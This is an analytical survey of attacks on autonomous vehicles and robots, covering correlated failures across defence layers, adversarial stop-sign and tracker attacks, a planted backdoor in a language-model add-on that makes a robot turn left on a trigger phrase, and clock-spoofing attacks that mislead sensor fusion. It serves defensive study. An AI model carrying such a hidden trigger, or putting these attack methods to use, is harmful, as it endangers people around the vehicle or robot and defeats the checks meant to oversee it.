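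Now suppose that 1 per cent of attacks defeat all three layers through a shared cause, while each layer's total miss rate stays at 10 per cent. Let m be the rate at which each layer misses the remaining attacks, independently of the others. Then

0.01 + 0.99m = 0.10, so m ≈ 0.091,

and the joint miss rate is

0.01 + 0.99m³ ≈ 0.0107.

About 107 attacks in 10,000 now get through, 100 of them because of the shared cause. Testing the three layers separately would give the same 10 per cent miss rate for each layer with or without that cause.

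*Defense in Depth* (2019) represents dependence as a factor that multiplies the next defence's chance of failing. In this example, each layer on its own misses 10 per cent of attacks. An attack that has passed the first layer has an 18 per cent chance of passing the second, a factor of 1.8, and an attack that has passed both has a 59 per cent chance of passing the third, a factor of 5.9. The third layer would stop 90 per cent of attacks if it faced all of them, but it stops only 41 per cent of those that get past the first two.

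A shared cause also changes which improvements are worth paying for:

| Design | Joint miss rate if all misses are independent | Joint miss rate with the shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Three layers, each missing 10% | 0.10% | 1.07% |
| Halve each layer's miss rate to 5% | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| Add a fourth layer that has the same shared cause | 0.01% | 1.01% |
| Halve the shared cause, to 0.5% of attacks | 0.10% | 0.59% |
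| Add a fourth layer that is independent of the other three | 0.01% | 0.11% |

Making every layer twice as good, or adding another layer of the same kind, barely reduces the joint miss rate here. Adding an independent fourth layer that misses one attack in ten cuts that rate to a tenth. This is the best quantitative argument for a separate safeguard, but it holds only if the safeguard's misses are independent of the other layers' misses.

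The 1 per cent is an assumption, and the true figure could be much higher. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) proves bounds on how often several events can occur together when only their separate probabilities are known. If three layers each miss 10 per cent of attacks, the bounds allow all three to miss the same attack between zero and 10 per cent of the time. The upper end is a hundred times the 0.1 per cent expected if the layers fail independently. Testing each layer separately does not narrow this range.

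### Shared causes

Engineers learned the value of independent safeguards from accidents and component failures before they applied the idea to attacks. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, warns that redundant barriers are not necessarily independent. When each barrier is reliable, even a small chance of a common-cause failure can account for most of the probability that they all fail. *Correlated Failures in Hybrid Post-Quantum and Quantum Key Distribution* (2026) cites work by Knight and Leveson that found high rates of common-cause failure in software systems as well.

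Several shared causes are plausible in a car or a plant:

| Shared cause | How layers fail together | Possible separation |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | The shared clock stalls, and the network check and residual test both treat old readings as current | A separate timer in the brake unit |
| Sensor | Perception and the command limit both use the lidar's distance | A safeguard with its own radar |
| Supplier | A compromised supplier sends validly signed code to several units | A different supplier for the safeguard |
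| Credentials | One administrator's account opens the firewall, the operator's workstation and the alarm server | Separate accounts and keys for each zone |

*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) illustrates the problem of a shared sensor, using AI reviewers instead of physical layers. In the simulation, three reviewers examined unsafe tasks, and the panel failed if at least two reviewers failed. The panel failed on 0.4 per cent of tasks in normal conditions and on 99.6 per cent when the reviewers received the same faulty observation. A shared error in computation had a smaller effect, raising the failure rate from 0.2 to 82 per cent. The researchers introduced these faults on purpose, so the results show how much damage a shared fault can do, but not how often one occurs.

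Critics who favour cross-layer analysis object that separate teams are badly placed to find attacks and failures that cross layers. One team owns the clock, another the freshness rule and a third the residual test, and each team's tests pass. Feng and colleagues argue that failures "rarely remain confined to their layer of origin". A perception model may be harmless on a server but dangerous once its output moves a machine. On this view, no one knows how often all the layers of a defence will miss the same attack or failure until someone analyses them together.

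Defenders of separate layers can accept the arithmetic and conclude that the layers need better separation, because a shared cause is a fault in that separation. Finding shared causes also takes much less work than modeling every attack. Safety engineers already use common cause analysis to look for single events that would break the assumption of independence. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) gives the example of debris from a burst aircraft engine that disables several components at once, and notes that safety standards often require the analysis. For a system with 30 parts and ten shared services, such as clocks, power supplies and administrator accounts, a table of which parts depend on which services has 300 entries, while a 30-fact attack graph has a billion or more states.

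This is a good reply for causes that appear in such a table. It is weaker where nothing is shared except the difficulty of the attack. Suppose that 90 per cent of attacks are easy and each of three layers misses 5 per cent of them, while the other 10 per cent are hard and each layer misses 55 per cent of those. Every layer still misses 10 per cent overall. Even if the misses are independent within each group, the joint rate is

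0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.55³ ≈ 0.017,

or 1.7 per cent, which is worse than in the example with the shared cause. Separate clocks, suppliers and passwords would not change it. The layers would need to differ in what they find hard, and designers can check that only by running the same attacks against all of them.

A second sensor or supplier adds cost and maintenance, and two suppliers may buy the same chip. Separation also doesn't help with hazards in which no link is broken. In the earlier example of the half-second-old distance reading, the network check and the command limit would both have let the car hold its speed even if they had used different clocks, suppliers and keys. A safeguard that measured the distance itself would find a gap of 21 metres, less than the 27 the car needs. One that relied on the same delayed message would read 30 metres and not brake.

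## Whether errors in a learning component reach physical action

Feng and colleagues write that failures rarely stay in the layer where they began, a claim about frequency that experiments can test. Most of the experiments concern driving. A component-level result describes one part's output, such as the share of camera frames in which a detector misses a stop sign, while a system-level result describes what the whole machine does, such as whether the car runs the sign. If errors usually spread, component-level results should predict system-level results fairly well.

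Few researchers have measured both a learning component's errors and their effect on physical action. In *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues (2024) looked for attacks on trained models that had caused a failure of the whole vehicle. Their search returned 9,748 papers. Filtering by venue left 1,125, and they ended up with 21.

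### Stop-sign attacks in a complete driving system

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, studied stickers that hide a stop sign from a trained detector. They took the strongest published attacks on four detectors: YOLO v2, YOLO v3, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. After printing full-size signs, they filmed them along a passing car's line of travel, at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They divided this stretch into nine ranges and recorded how often each detector found the sign in each.

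A simulated car then drove towards a stop sign, and the simulator deleted detections at the measured rates. If an attack worked in 60 per cent of frames at a given distance, each detection at that distance had a 60 per cent chance of being deleted. The surviving detections went through a tracker, a planner from Baidu's Apollo driving software and a controller from OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system. Each setting had ten runs, at 25, 30 and 35 mph.

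None of the attacks caused a stop-sign violation. The most successful one hid the sign in 71.2 per cent of frames, averaged over the nine ranges, and the others hid it in 5.2 to 53.3 per cent.

The difference comes from the tracker and the brakes. A tracker links detections in successive frames into one object and keeps it for a while when the detector misses it. The sign therefore doesn't have to be detected in every frame, as long as it is in the tracker when the car reaches the last point at which it can still stop. With braking of 6 metres per second squared, as in the earlier braking example, that point is about 10 metres from the line at 25 mph, 15 at 30 mph and 20 at 35 mph. One attack on YOLO v3 had a component-level success rate of 53.1 per cent, but between 15 and 20 metres the detector still found the sign in 90.4 per cent of frames, so a car at 30 mph had the sign in its tracker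 before it was too late to brake.

The figure of 71.2 per cent also overstates the sticker's effect. In the five farthest ranges, YOLO v2 could not detect an ordinary stop sign either. Averaging its results for the unaltered sign in the same way gives a "success" rate of 66.4 per cent, so the sticker added only about five percentage points.

### Attacks designed for the whole car

Wang and colleagues then redesigned the attacks to account for the car's braking distance and how a sign grows in the camera's view. The new versions focused on distances where missing the sign could still change the outcome. The table gives the results for speeds at which the car always stopped for an unaltered sign.

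| Detector | Component-level success, all distances | Success at the distances that matter | Violations, original attack | Violations, redesigned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v2 | 71.2% → 87.8% | 33.1% → 84.6% | 0% at 25 mph | 100% at 25 mph |
| YOLO v3 | 53.3% → 70.4% | 33.8% → 65.6% | 0% at 25 and 30 mph | 40% at 25 mph, 100% at 30 mph |
| YOLO v5 | 41.0% → 62.3% | 26.6% → 57.4% | 0% at 25, 30 and 35 mph | 10% at 25 mph, 80% at 30 mph, 100% at 35 mph |

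Violations rose by about 70 percentage points on average, which the overall component score would not have predicted. An attack that hid the sign from YOLO v5 in 62.3 per cent of frames made the car run the sign in every trial at 35 mph, while the original attack on YOLO v2 scored 71.2 per cent but caused no violations. Partly redesigning the YOLO v2 attack raised its overall score by only three points, to 74.2 per cent, but raised violations at 25 mph from zero to 90 per cent. Its success at the distances that matter rose from 33.1 to 54.7 per cent.

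The original result of zero violations also depended on strong brakes. When the researchers limited braking to 3.4 metres per second squared, a car at 35 mph needed about 36 metres to stop, and at that distance the original attack on YOLO v5 worked nearly all the time. The attack then caused violations in 20 per cent of runs with Apollo's tracker settings and 50 per cent with those of Autoware, another open-source driving system. With the stronger brakes, both figures were zero.

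The result also did not extend to pedestrians. An existing attack using a printed T-shirt to hide its wearer led to collisions in about 47 per cent of simulated runs, and a redesigned version raised this to 82 per cent. The finding that the system absorbed every error is therefore limited to stop signs at ordinary speeds with firm braking.

These experiments favoured the attacker because the attacker knew the detector's internal workings and the car had no lidar to check the camera against. But the simulator deleted each detection independently of the last, which favoured the car.

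### Scattered and clustered misses

Suppose a detector misses a stopped car in 70 per cent of frames, and the camera delivers 30 frames a second. Suppose also that the tracker needs three detections within a second to register the car. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance of at least three detections in 30 frames is

1 − (0.7³⁰ + 30 × 0.3 × 0.7²⁹ + 435 × 0.3² × 0.7²⁸) ≈ 0.998,

where the terms in brackets are the chances of no detections, one and two. A detector that fails most of the time therefore supports a tracker that fails in about one second out of 500.

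Now let the misses cluster, while the share of missed frames stays at 70 per cent.

| How the misses fall | Chance of at least three detections in 30 frames |
|---|---|
| Each frame independently | 99.8% |
| In blocks of ten frames, each block wholly missed or wholly seen | 65.7% |
| All 30 frames missed or all 30 seen | 30% |

In the last row the tracker adds nothing, because 30 looks at the same scene provide no more information than one. If the tracker needs three detections in a row, its chance of success in one second falls to about 44 per cent even when misses are independent.

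A detector's misses usually cluster in time, because whatever hides a car in one frame, such as glare, rain or a pattern on its bumper, is usually still there a thirtieth of a second later. According to *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019), detections close together in time are highly correlated, although the standard tracking model assumes they are independent.

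*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) analyses a case similar to the braking example, with a stopped car ahead. The tracker drops the car after the detector misses it in nine consecutive frames, and five more misses lead to a crash. If a detector missed one frame in ten, each independently of the others, the chance of 14 misses in a row from any given frame would be one in a hundred trillion, but a single cause lasting half a second could produce all 14. *The missing link* (2021), on safety cases for perception, explains that hazards come from sequences of errors while a detector works on one frame at a time, so engineers testing it have to justify the step from single frames to sequences.

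An attacker can also use the tracker's memory to attack the car. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) examined trackers with typical settings at 30 frames a second, which register an object after 6 frames and drop it after 60 consecutive misses. Even an attack that hid the object in 98 per cent of frames would cause 60 misses in a row only 30 per cent of the time if its failures were independent.

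Reporting the object in slightly the wrong place was far more effective than hiding it. The tracker estimates an object's speed from its successive positions, so a few false positions produced a false speed, and the tracker's estimate drifted away from the real object. On 20 recorded driving clips, this took two or three frames on average. With three frames, the attack succeeded nearly every time, while hiding the object succeeded at most 25 per cent of the time. The false track could then last for two seconds. Jia and colleagues did not connect the tracker to a car, so their results do not show whether these errors reach physical action.

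### Sign recognition in production cars

Simulated cars may differ from those on sale. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published sign-hiding attacks on four production models from 2023 and 2024. They drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park and repeated each of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car three times. The attack never worked in 28 combinations and always worked in the other two, both of which involved the same car's recognition of stop signs. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, compared with an average of 51.6 per cent in the original papers.

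The researchers suggest that memory is one reason. Three of the four models remembered a sign until they had driven past it, even when the researchers had shown it for one second and then hidden it for a minute. If a car has n separate chances to register a sign, and an attack succeeds at each with probability p, then

hiding a real sign succeeds with probability pⁿ, and

adding a false sign succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

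If p is 50 per cent and there are five independent chances, hiding a sign succeeds 3 per cent of the time and adding a false one succeeds 97 per cent of the time. Memory protects the car from a missed sign but makes it more vulnerable to a false one, so the same component-level score can mean that the system absorbs almost every error or that it almost certainly fails, depending on which error the attacker wants.

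The test results give this explanation limited support. The car that the attacks defeated remembers stop signs, and the one model that did not remember them resisted every attack. A simpler explanation for many of the failed attacks is that the researchers designed the stickers using other detectors, and the stickers did not work on the cars' own detectors. The tests also counted an attack as successful if the dashboard failed to show the sign, and nobody measured whether the car would have braked.

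Later work in simulation gives more direct evidence that an error must persist to affect the car's motion. In *Dynamic Deception* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues, 2026), pedestrians wore shirts with a flower design altered so that it resembled a stop sign to a trained model. One pedestrian made the driving model detect extra stop signs but never stopped the car. Two pedestrians standing still, each wearing half the design, did not stop it in any of ten runs. When the two walked alongside the car and stayed in view, it stopped in five of ten runs.

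The altered flower stopped the car in five of ten runs, but in the control runs the same flower without the adversarial alteration did so in three of ten, and plain shirts in one of ten. The difference between five and three could easily be chance. The experiment supports the effect of a large image that stays in view more than the effect of the adversarial pattern. Although the altered flower stopped the car more often than the plain one, the component-level measure ranked it lower. It produced 13.9 stop-sign reports for every pedestrian report, compared with 25.6 for the plain flower.

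### Correct perception followed by an unsafe plan

So far the component tests have mostly overstated the danger. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (Cercola, Luo and colleagues, October 2026) describes a case in which such tests would understate it, with no attacker involved. The driving model in the study, Alpamayo-1.5, takes in camera images and the car's recent motion, writes out its reasoning and then generates a trajectory.

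The researchers placed a stationary obstacle in the car's lane in a simulator and compared each scene with an identical one without it. A simple classifier using the model's internal representation of the images could distinguish the two scenes with a score of 0.998, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But 58.1 per cent of the planned trajectories ran into the obstacle, a failure that a test of perception alone would have missed.

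The plans depended mostly on how fast the car had been going. Removing the record of its recent motion changed the planned movement along the road roughly ten times as much as blanking out the cameras. In another test, the researchers turned a stopped vehicle so that it stood across the lane instead of along it. The share of written explanations that called for a stop rose from 10.4 to 99 per cent, but the distance the car planned to travel changed by 41 centimetres.

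*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that repeated planning can compensate for perception errors, which tests on a fixed recording cannot capture. Here, repeated planning was not enough to prevent collisions. In 24 scenes where a car ahead stopped and the model had to brake, it slowed by about 2 metres a second compared with its normal driving but still hit the car in 13. The model had looked safe on recordings of real driving, where only 2.5 per cent of its plans entered the space of a stationary object. Such recordings contain few situations that require late braking because human drivers seldom get into them.

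Cercola and colleagues then added a term that steered the trajectory away from the obstacle as the model generated it, without changing the model's trained weights. When given the obstacle's exact position, this method eliminated all 13 collisions. The model had the information and was able to brake, but the information had too little effect on its braking. In the five-layer scheme, the failure was entirely within the learning components, and it led to collisions because the later stages had no independent basis for rejecting a plausible trajectory.

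*ReasonBreak* (2026), a study of attacks on driving models that reason in words, found that the attacks' effect on safety varied with the model and the kind of accident, and that errors measured on fixed recordings did not fully predict this effect.

### Small cars with a direct path to the steering

Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, tested attacks on small physical research vehicles that follow a track at 1 to 2 metres a second. A trained network looks at each camera image and outputs a point to steer towards, and a simple controller converts the point into a steering command. The vehicles have no tracker and no other sensor to check their single camera against.

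Each run lasted 13 seconds, with five seconds of normal driving followed by eight under attack. The researchers made ten runs for each attack and measured how far the steering value moved from its normal average.

| Interference | Steering deviation | Processing time | Frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | – | – |
| Image altered in one step | 0.272 | +24% | −21% |
| Image altered in ten steps | 0.419 | +3,360% | −69% |
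| Synthetic road image in place of the camera's | 0.342 | +9% | −1% |
| False lane lines projected onto the track | 0.274 | −7% | +4% |
| Network's output changed before it reached the controller | 0.723 | +2% | 0% |

Every perception attack in the table moved the steering by at least 15 times the normal variation. The motor software limited the steering angle and how quickly it could change, but commands within those limits went through. The vehicle kept no memory of earlier frames, so it had nothing to compare a false frame with.

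The ten-step attack also affected timing. The attack program ran on the vehicle's own computer and used so much of its capacity that the frame rate fell by more than two thirds. An attacker who prepared the false images elsewhere would avoid this slowdown.

Nguyen and colleagues did not measure whether the vehicles left the track. Steering deviation is closer to physical action than a detector's score, but it is still a proxy, since a large error lasting a fraction of a second may do less harm than a small one that persists. They also tested no defences, so the experiment shows that errors spread in a simple system but not how much of the deviation a tracker or a second sensor would have removed.

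### Attacks as a sequence of choices

Most of these experiments used an attack fixed in advance, so the system had to withstand only one kind of error. *Data Manipulation Attacks Against Machine Learning Integrated Cyber-Physical Systems* (Choi, Alfeld and Ma, November 2026) considers an attacker who keeps choosing what to do as the system changes. The paper describes work in progress and contains a mathematical framework and example configurations, but no measurements.

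It represents a driverless car by six states: stopped, accelerating, lane keeping, decelerating, passing and parking. In each state the attacker picks the action they would like the car to take and tries to fool the trained models into taking it. If α is the chance that this works, the probability of moving to a next state s′ is

α × (1 if s′ is the state the attacker wants, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × (the normal probability of s′).

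The attacker gets a reward for reaching a target state, and the reward shrinks the longer this takes. This is a Markov decision process, and standard methods for solving it yield a policy, which is a rule giving the best action in every state the car can be in.

An attacker's best action in one state depends on weaknesses in others. An attacker who wants to stop a car that is keeping its lane could first push it towards decelerating or towards parking. The better choice depends on how easily the attacker can then bring the car from that state to a stop, which may involve sensors that the lane-keeping software never uses. A tester who examined only the models active during lane keeping would therefore miss part of what determines the risk. The planner's settings also matter, because a car set to favour overtaking will drive around a false obstacle that would stop a car with more cautious settings.

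An attacker who can try repeatedly is much more likely to succeed. Suppose the attacker must push the car from lane keeping to decelerating and then to stopped, and each attempt works 30 per cent of the time. With one attempt at each step, the chance of success is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent. If the attacker can make ten attempts in all and the car stays in its current state after a failed one, the chance rises to 85 per cent. If the car instead returns to lane keeping whenever an attempt to stop it fails, the attacker needs two successes in a row, and the chance is about 50 per cent. Returning quickly to normal driving therefore absorbs some errors, but this protection weakens as the number of attempts grows.

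The framework assumes that the attacker knows the car's state machine and that a failed attempt leaves the car behaving normally. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a real attempt might produce a third action that neither side intended. They leave for future work how to redesign the state machine to resist such policies.

### Hidden triggers in language-model-controlled robots

Robots that take instructions in ordinary language have a different boundary between the learning component and control. The model must turn each request into a command in a strict format, with fields for speed, turning rate and duration, because the control software executes nothing else. The trigger experiment mentioned earlier, under coupling interfaces, used this setup.

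Xie and Wei-Kocsis (2026), in *From Prompt to Physical Action*, assumed that a robot's builder had downloaded a small add-on for a language model from an untrustworthy source. With the add-on, the model behaved normally until a request contained a particular everyday phrase, which was meant to make the robot turn left whatever the user had asked for. They tested the attack with four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, in a simulator and on a small wheeled robot.

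In one version, the hidden behaviour affected a plain-language instruction that the model wrote as an intermediate step. The trigger changed this instruction, but when the software then prompted the model for the formatted command, the model generally reverted to the user's request, so the robot moved correctly. Xie and Wei-Kocsis describe this version as unreliable but give no success rate.

In the other version, the hidden behaviour produced the formatted command directly. It made the robot turn left in 83 per cent of triggered requests on average, while the model handled more than 93 per cent of ordinary requests correctly and responded in under a second. The command passed the control software's format check, which could not detect that it differed from what the user wanted.

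The first version failed because a later stage could still draw on the original request. The researchers used the same principle to build a defence, in which a second language model compared each command with the request and blocked any that did not match. This cut the attack's success to 20 per cent without noticeably affecting normal use, but it raised the response time to 8 to 9 seconds. A slow indoor robot might tolerate that delay, but a car at 40 mph would travel about 150 metres before the system responded.

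### Conditions for absorption and propagation

Whether a learning component's error reaches physical action depends more on what the rest of the system does with the component's output than on how often the component is wrong.

| | Absorption is more likely when | Propagation is more likely when |
|---|---|---|
| Timing of errors | They are scattered, or come while there is still room to brake | They cluster just before the last point at which the car can stop |
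| Memory | It retains a correct earlier detection | It retains a false object or a false speed |
| Later stages | They can compare the output with the original request or another sensor | They check only its format or range |
| Physical margin | Speeds are low and brakes are strong | Stopping distances are long |
| Attacker | Makes one attempt without knowing the system | Knows the system, or can keep trying |

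Trackers and firm brakes are ordinary engineering, not designed as security measures, but they defeated every one of the original stop-sign attacks in the main experiment. This is evidence for the value of strong separate layers, and against the idea that an error in a trained model will usually affect how the vehicle drives. The same components gave much less protection against attacks that took them into account, and none of them could correct a model that recognised an obstacle and still drove the vehicle into it.

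A component test can therefore overstate or understate the physical effect of an error. Interpreting its result requires a few facts from other layers, mainly how long the tracker retains past detections, the car's stopping distance and which inputs the controller accepts. This is much less information than a full attack graph requires, but a team that tests only the detector will not have it.

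## Whether faults in timing, networks and firmware can pass every local check

In the experiments on learning components, something in the model's input, output or plan was wrong. Faults lower in the system can cause harm even when every image, distance and command is genuine. The most detailed study of this, *Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues, 2025), presents an attack called DejaVu, which leaves the sensor data intact but misleads the car about when the sensors recorded it.

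### Pairing camera images with lidar sweeps

A car's cameras typically take 30 to 60 images a second, while its lidar makes 10 to 20 sweeps. An image therefore seldom coincides exactly with a sweep, and software has to decide which ones belong together before a trained network can merge them. In ROS 2, a widely used robotics middleware, a program called a synchronizer keeps a short queue of recent messages from each sensor. It matches an image with the sweep whose timestamp is closest and accepts the pair if

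|t_C − t_L| ≤ τ,

where t_C and t_L are the timestamps on the camera and lidar messages, and τ is a tolerance, set to 0.1 seconds in the researchers' hardware tests. The left-hand side is the reported misalignment. The true misalignment is |u_C − u_L|, where u_C and u_L are the moments when the sensors actually captured the scene. The synchronizer has no access to those moments and does not examine the contents of the messages.

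Suppose a camera takes an image at 12.30 seconds and a lidar makes a sweep at 12.10 seconds. With correct timestamps, the synchronizer calculates a misalignment of 0.2 seconds and rejects the pair. If the lidar message is timestamped 12.29 instead, the synchronizer calculates a misalignment of 0.01 seconds and accepts the pair, although the true misalignment is still 0.2 seconds.

The pairing works only if three assumptions hold:

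- The protocol that synchronizes the car's clocks is secure, so all the clocks agree.
- Each sensor unit puts the correct time on its messages.
- The middleware delivers messages that are authentic, unaltered and recent.

An old lidar sweep shows each object where it used to be. The error is the relative speed multiplied by the delay, so at 20 metres a second a delay of 0.1 seconds shifts an object by 2 metres. An oncoming car then appears 2 metres too far away in the lidar data, while the camera image shows it in the right place. In the braking example, the car needs 27 metres to stop. If it waited to brake until the delayed sweep showed the stopped car 27 metres away, it would hit that car at about 4.6 metres a second, or 10 mph.

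A small misalignment can occur without an attacker. With ten sweeps a second, the nearest sweep is at most 0.05 seconds from any image. If the network loses one sweep, the nearest can be 0.1 seconds away, which is still within the tolerance. *AsyncBEV* (Wang, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) notes that network latency, hardware failures and processing bottlenecks often cause such offsets, and proposes an extra trained module to make detection less sensitive to them.

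### Effects on detection and tracking

Shahriar and colleagues delayed data from KITTI and nuScenes, two public collections of recorded drives, and ran three trained models on the delayed data. The detection scores below are average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a detector misses objects or reports false ones.

| Model and task | Delay | Result for cars |
|---|---|---|
| MVXNet, detection (KITTI) | Lidar, one frame | 84.1 → 9.7, a fall of 88.5% |
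| MVXNet, detection (KITTI) | Camera, up to five frames | Almost no change |
| BEVFusion, detection (nuScenes) | Lidar, one frame | 88.8 → 30.5 |
| BEVFusion, detection (nuScenes) | Camera, one frame | A fall of 7.4% |
| BEVFusion, detection (nuScenes) | Both, one frame | 88.8 → 9.6 |
| MMF-JDT, tracking (KITTI) | Camera, three frames | Tracking accuracy falls by 73% |

The detectors depended mostly on the lidar, and the tracker mostly on the camera. An engineer who used only the detection results to decide which sensor's clock to protect would leave the tracker exposed.

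These are component-level results, and a fall of 88.5 per cent does not mean that the car fails to notice 88.5 per cent of vehicles. A common rule counts a car as detected only if the predicted box and the true box share at least 70 per cent of their combined area. For a car 4 metres long and a box displaced by d metres along its length, that share is

(4 − d) / (4 + d),

which falls below 0.7 once d exceeds about 0.7 metres. A one-sweep delay displaces the box that far at a relative speed of only 7 metres a second. Under this rule, a detector that placed every car a metre too far back would score almost nothing, but a cautious planner might still brake in time. With a delay of five frames, Shahriar and colleagues observed both kinds of error: boxes that had shifted towards the objects' earlier positions and some objects missing altogether.

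The tracking results show that a score can also stay high when the data are old. Delaying both sensors by the same five frames reduced tracking accuracy by only 1.4 per cent, compared with 60.5 per cent when the delays varied at random. At ten frames a second, the tracker with equal delays was working from a scene half a second old. A car at 40 mph would have travelled nine metres in that time.

### From the network to a collision

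To test whether an attacker could cause such delays, the researchers connected four small computers with automotive Ethernet. One replayed recorded images, another replayed lidar sweeps, and a third paired and merged the two. The fourth, the attacker's, sent no sensor data. It claimed to be the best clock on the network, a claim the synchronization protocol accepts without authentication, and then sent the other computers a false time. Before the attack, the true misalignment between paired images and sweeps stayed within 0.1 seconds. During the five-second attack it rose sharply, but the synchronizer kept accepting pairs.

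A simple message counter would probably have detected this attack. ROS 2 does not publish a message with an earlier timestamp than the previous one, so each time the attacker set the clocks back by a fifth of a second, the sensors stopped sending for about that long. In another test on the same hardware, the lidar computer put false timestamps on its own messages, and the synchronizer matched images with the wrong sweeps. An authentication code would not have helped, because the messages came from the genuine unit. But the timestamps were five seconds in the future, so the receiver could have detected the error by comparing them with its own clock. Smaller offsets would be harder to distinguish from ordinary jitter.

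Shahriar and colleagues tested the physical consequences in simulation, running Autoware, the open-source driving system, on a virtual map of a Tokyo district. A malicious program posed as the car's three lidars and republished old sweeps with new timestamps. In one scenario, the car did not detect an oncoming truck and hit it head-on at an intersection. In another, it braked hard for a vehicle that had already passed. The old data also disturbed the car's estimate of its position, and the car ran into a kerb. The study describes individual scenarios and does not report how often each outcome occurred.

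This simulation is weaker evidence for the claim about local checks than the collisions suggest. The most serious outcome came from the experiment with the weakest network protection. ROS 2 does not authenticate publishers by default, so the forged messages did not have to pass a network check. The genuine lidars could also keep transmitting, and a rate monitor would then count about twice the usual number of messages. The simulated car used its camera only for traffic lights, so the crash resulted from stale lidar data, not from a mismatch between lidar and camera. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the attack on a physical vehicle, where varying network delays would make precise timing harder for the attacker.

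### Why existing perception defences might miss it

Shahriar and colleagues expect DejaVu to evade three published defences. PercepGuard checks whether an object's movement fits its label, so a "person" moving like a car raises an alarm, but cars in a replayed sweep still move like cars. Connecting the Dots looks for objects that do not belong together in a scene, but a scene from a tenth of a second earlier contains the same objects. PhyScout looks for conflicts between sensors, and the researchers argue that a shift within the synchronizer's tolerance creates no obvious conflict.

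The paper did not test the three defences against its attack, so the claim that they would miss it is a prediction. The prediction is convincing for the first two, which do not check how old the data is. It is less certain for PhyScout, because a 2-metre displacement between an image and a point cloud is a conflict that a sufficiently sensitive detector could find.

The same group then built such a detector, described by Shahriar, Al Barat and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Temporal Misalignment Attacks in Multimodal Fusion for Autonomous Driving*. The detector, Aion, has a trained encoder that converts each image and each sweep into a list of 256 numbers. Training makes the lists similar when the image and the sweep come from the same moment and less similar as the gap between them grows. The penalty for similarity between frames i and j is weighted by

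tanh(|i − j| / s),

where s is a setting that controls how quickly the weight rises. Two adjacent frames, which really do look alike, therefore get a mild penalty, and distant frames get nearly the full one.

In use, Aion compares several recent images with several recent sweeps and arranges the similarities in a grid. If the streams agree, the highest values lie on the diagonal, where each image is paired with the sweep from the same moment. Aion then uses dynamic time warping, a standard technique, to find the path through the grid with the greatest total similarity. It raises its anomaly score when the path leaves the diagonal or the total falls.

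The researchers tested seven patterns of delay, including frozen frames, jitter and slow drift. The table gives AUROC and recall. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked window gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Recall is the share of individual attacked windows detected, with the false-alarm rate held below 1 per cent.

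| Attack | AUROC, KITTI | AUROC, nuScenes | Recall, KITTI | Recall, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor, all seven patterns | 0.92–0.97 | 0.93–0.98 | 3–71% | 25–49% |
| Both sensors, five irregular patterns | 0.87–0.93 | 0.91–0.94 | 27–64% | 29–42% |
| Both sensors, frames in reverse order | 0.52 | 0.51 | 100% | 1% |
| Both sensors frozen together | 0.13 | 0.10 | 6% | 0.3% |

The AUROC figures look much better than the recall figures because they average over every possible threshold, including ones that would produce constant false alarms. One entry pairs 100 per cent recall with an AUROC of 0.52, which is inconsistent because a detector that flags every attack with fewer than 1 per cent false alarms must have an AUROC of at least 0.99. The researchers rescaled the similarity grids before setting the threshold for recall, which may explain the inconsistency, but the 100 per cent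 recall figure deserves little weight.

Aion may still detect an attack even if its recall for each window is low. If each window had a 35 per cent chance of raising an alarm and the windows were independent, the chance of at least one alarm in ten windows would be 98.7 per cent. The true figure is probably lower because the windows overlap.

The detector has a blind spot when two sensors freeze. The score of 0.10 means that attacked windows usually looked more normal than unattacked ones, because two frozen streams match each other perfectly. Shahriar and colleagues point out that a parked car in a quiet street produces the same pattern, so reversing the rule would raise alarms at every red light. They suggest adding motion sensors or CAN data as an independent reference. Such data could show, for example, that the wheels were still turning while both streams showed a motionless scene.

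Aion takes 3.26 milliseconds on an ordinary graphics card, and frames arrive 50 to 100 milliseconds apart, so a car could run it continuously. It reads processed camera and lidar data but nothing from the clocks or the network. In the five-layer scheme it is therefore a local check on the learning components' inputs, yet it detects many faults that originate in the network. A simpler local check, which measured only whether timestamps arrived at regular intervals, was somewhat useful but did worse than Aion, with an AUROC often below 0.8 on KITTI and below 0.7 on nuScenes. DejaVu can pass the checks that cars commonly have, but this does not show that it can pass every check that one layer could contain.

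### Whether authenticated time would have been enough

Supporters of separate layers can reply that the clock protocol and the middleware lacked ordinary protection, and that adding it would have prevented the attack without any analysis of perception. They are largely right about two of the three assumptions. If the computers had accepted time only from an authenticated reference clock, the attacker's computer could not have taken over that role. If the middleware had authenticated its publishers, the malicious program could not have posed as the lidars in Autoware, and the simulated collisions would not have happened in that way.

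An attacker can still disturb a clock by delaying authentic messages. Clocks commonly estimate their error by exchanging messages with the reference and assuming that messages take equally long in each direction. Adding d seconds in only one direction makes the estimate wrong by d/2. To create an error of 0.1 seconds, the attacker would have to delay messages by 0.2 seconds. Clocks in cars often have to agree to within a microsecond, so a limit on travel time would expose a delay that long. Authentication and such a limit would together prevent clock errors large enough to displace a car by metres.

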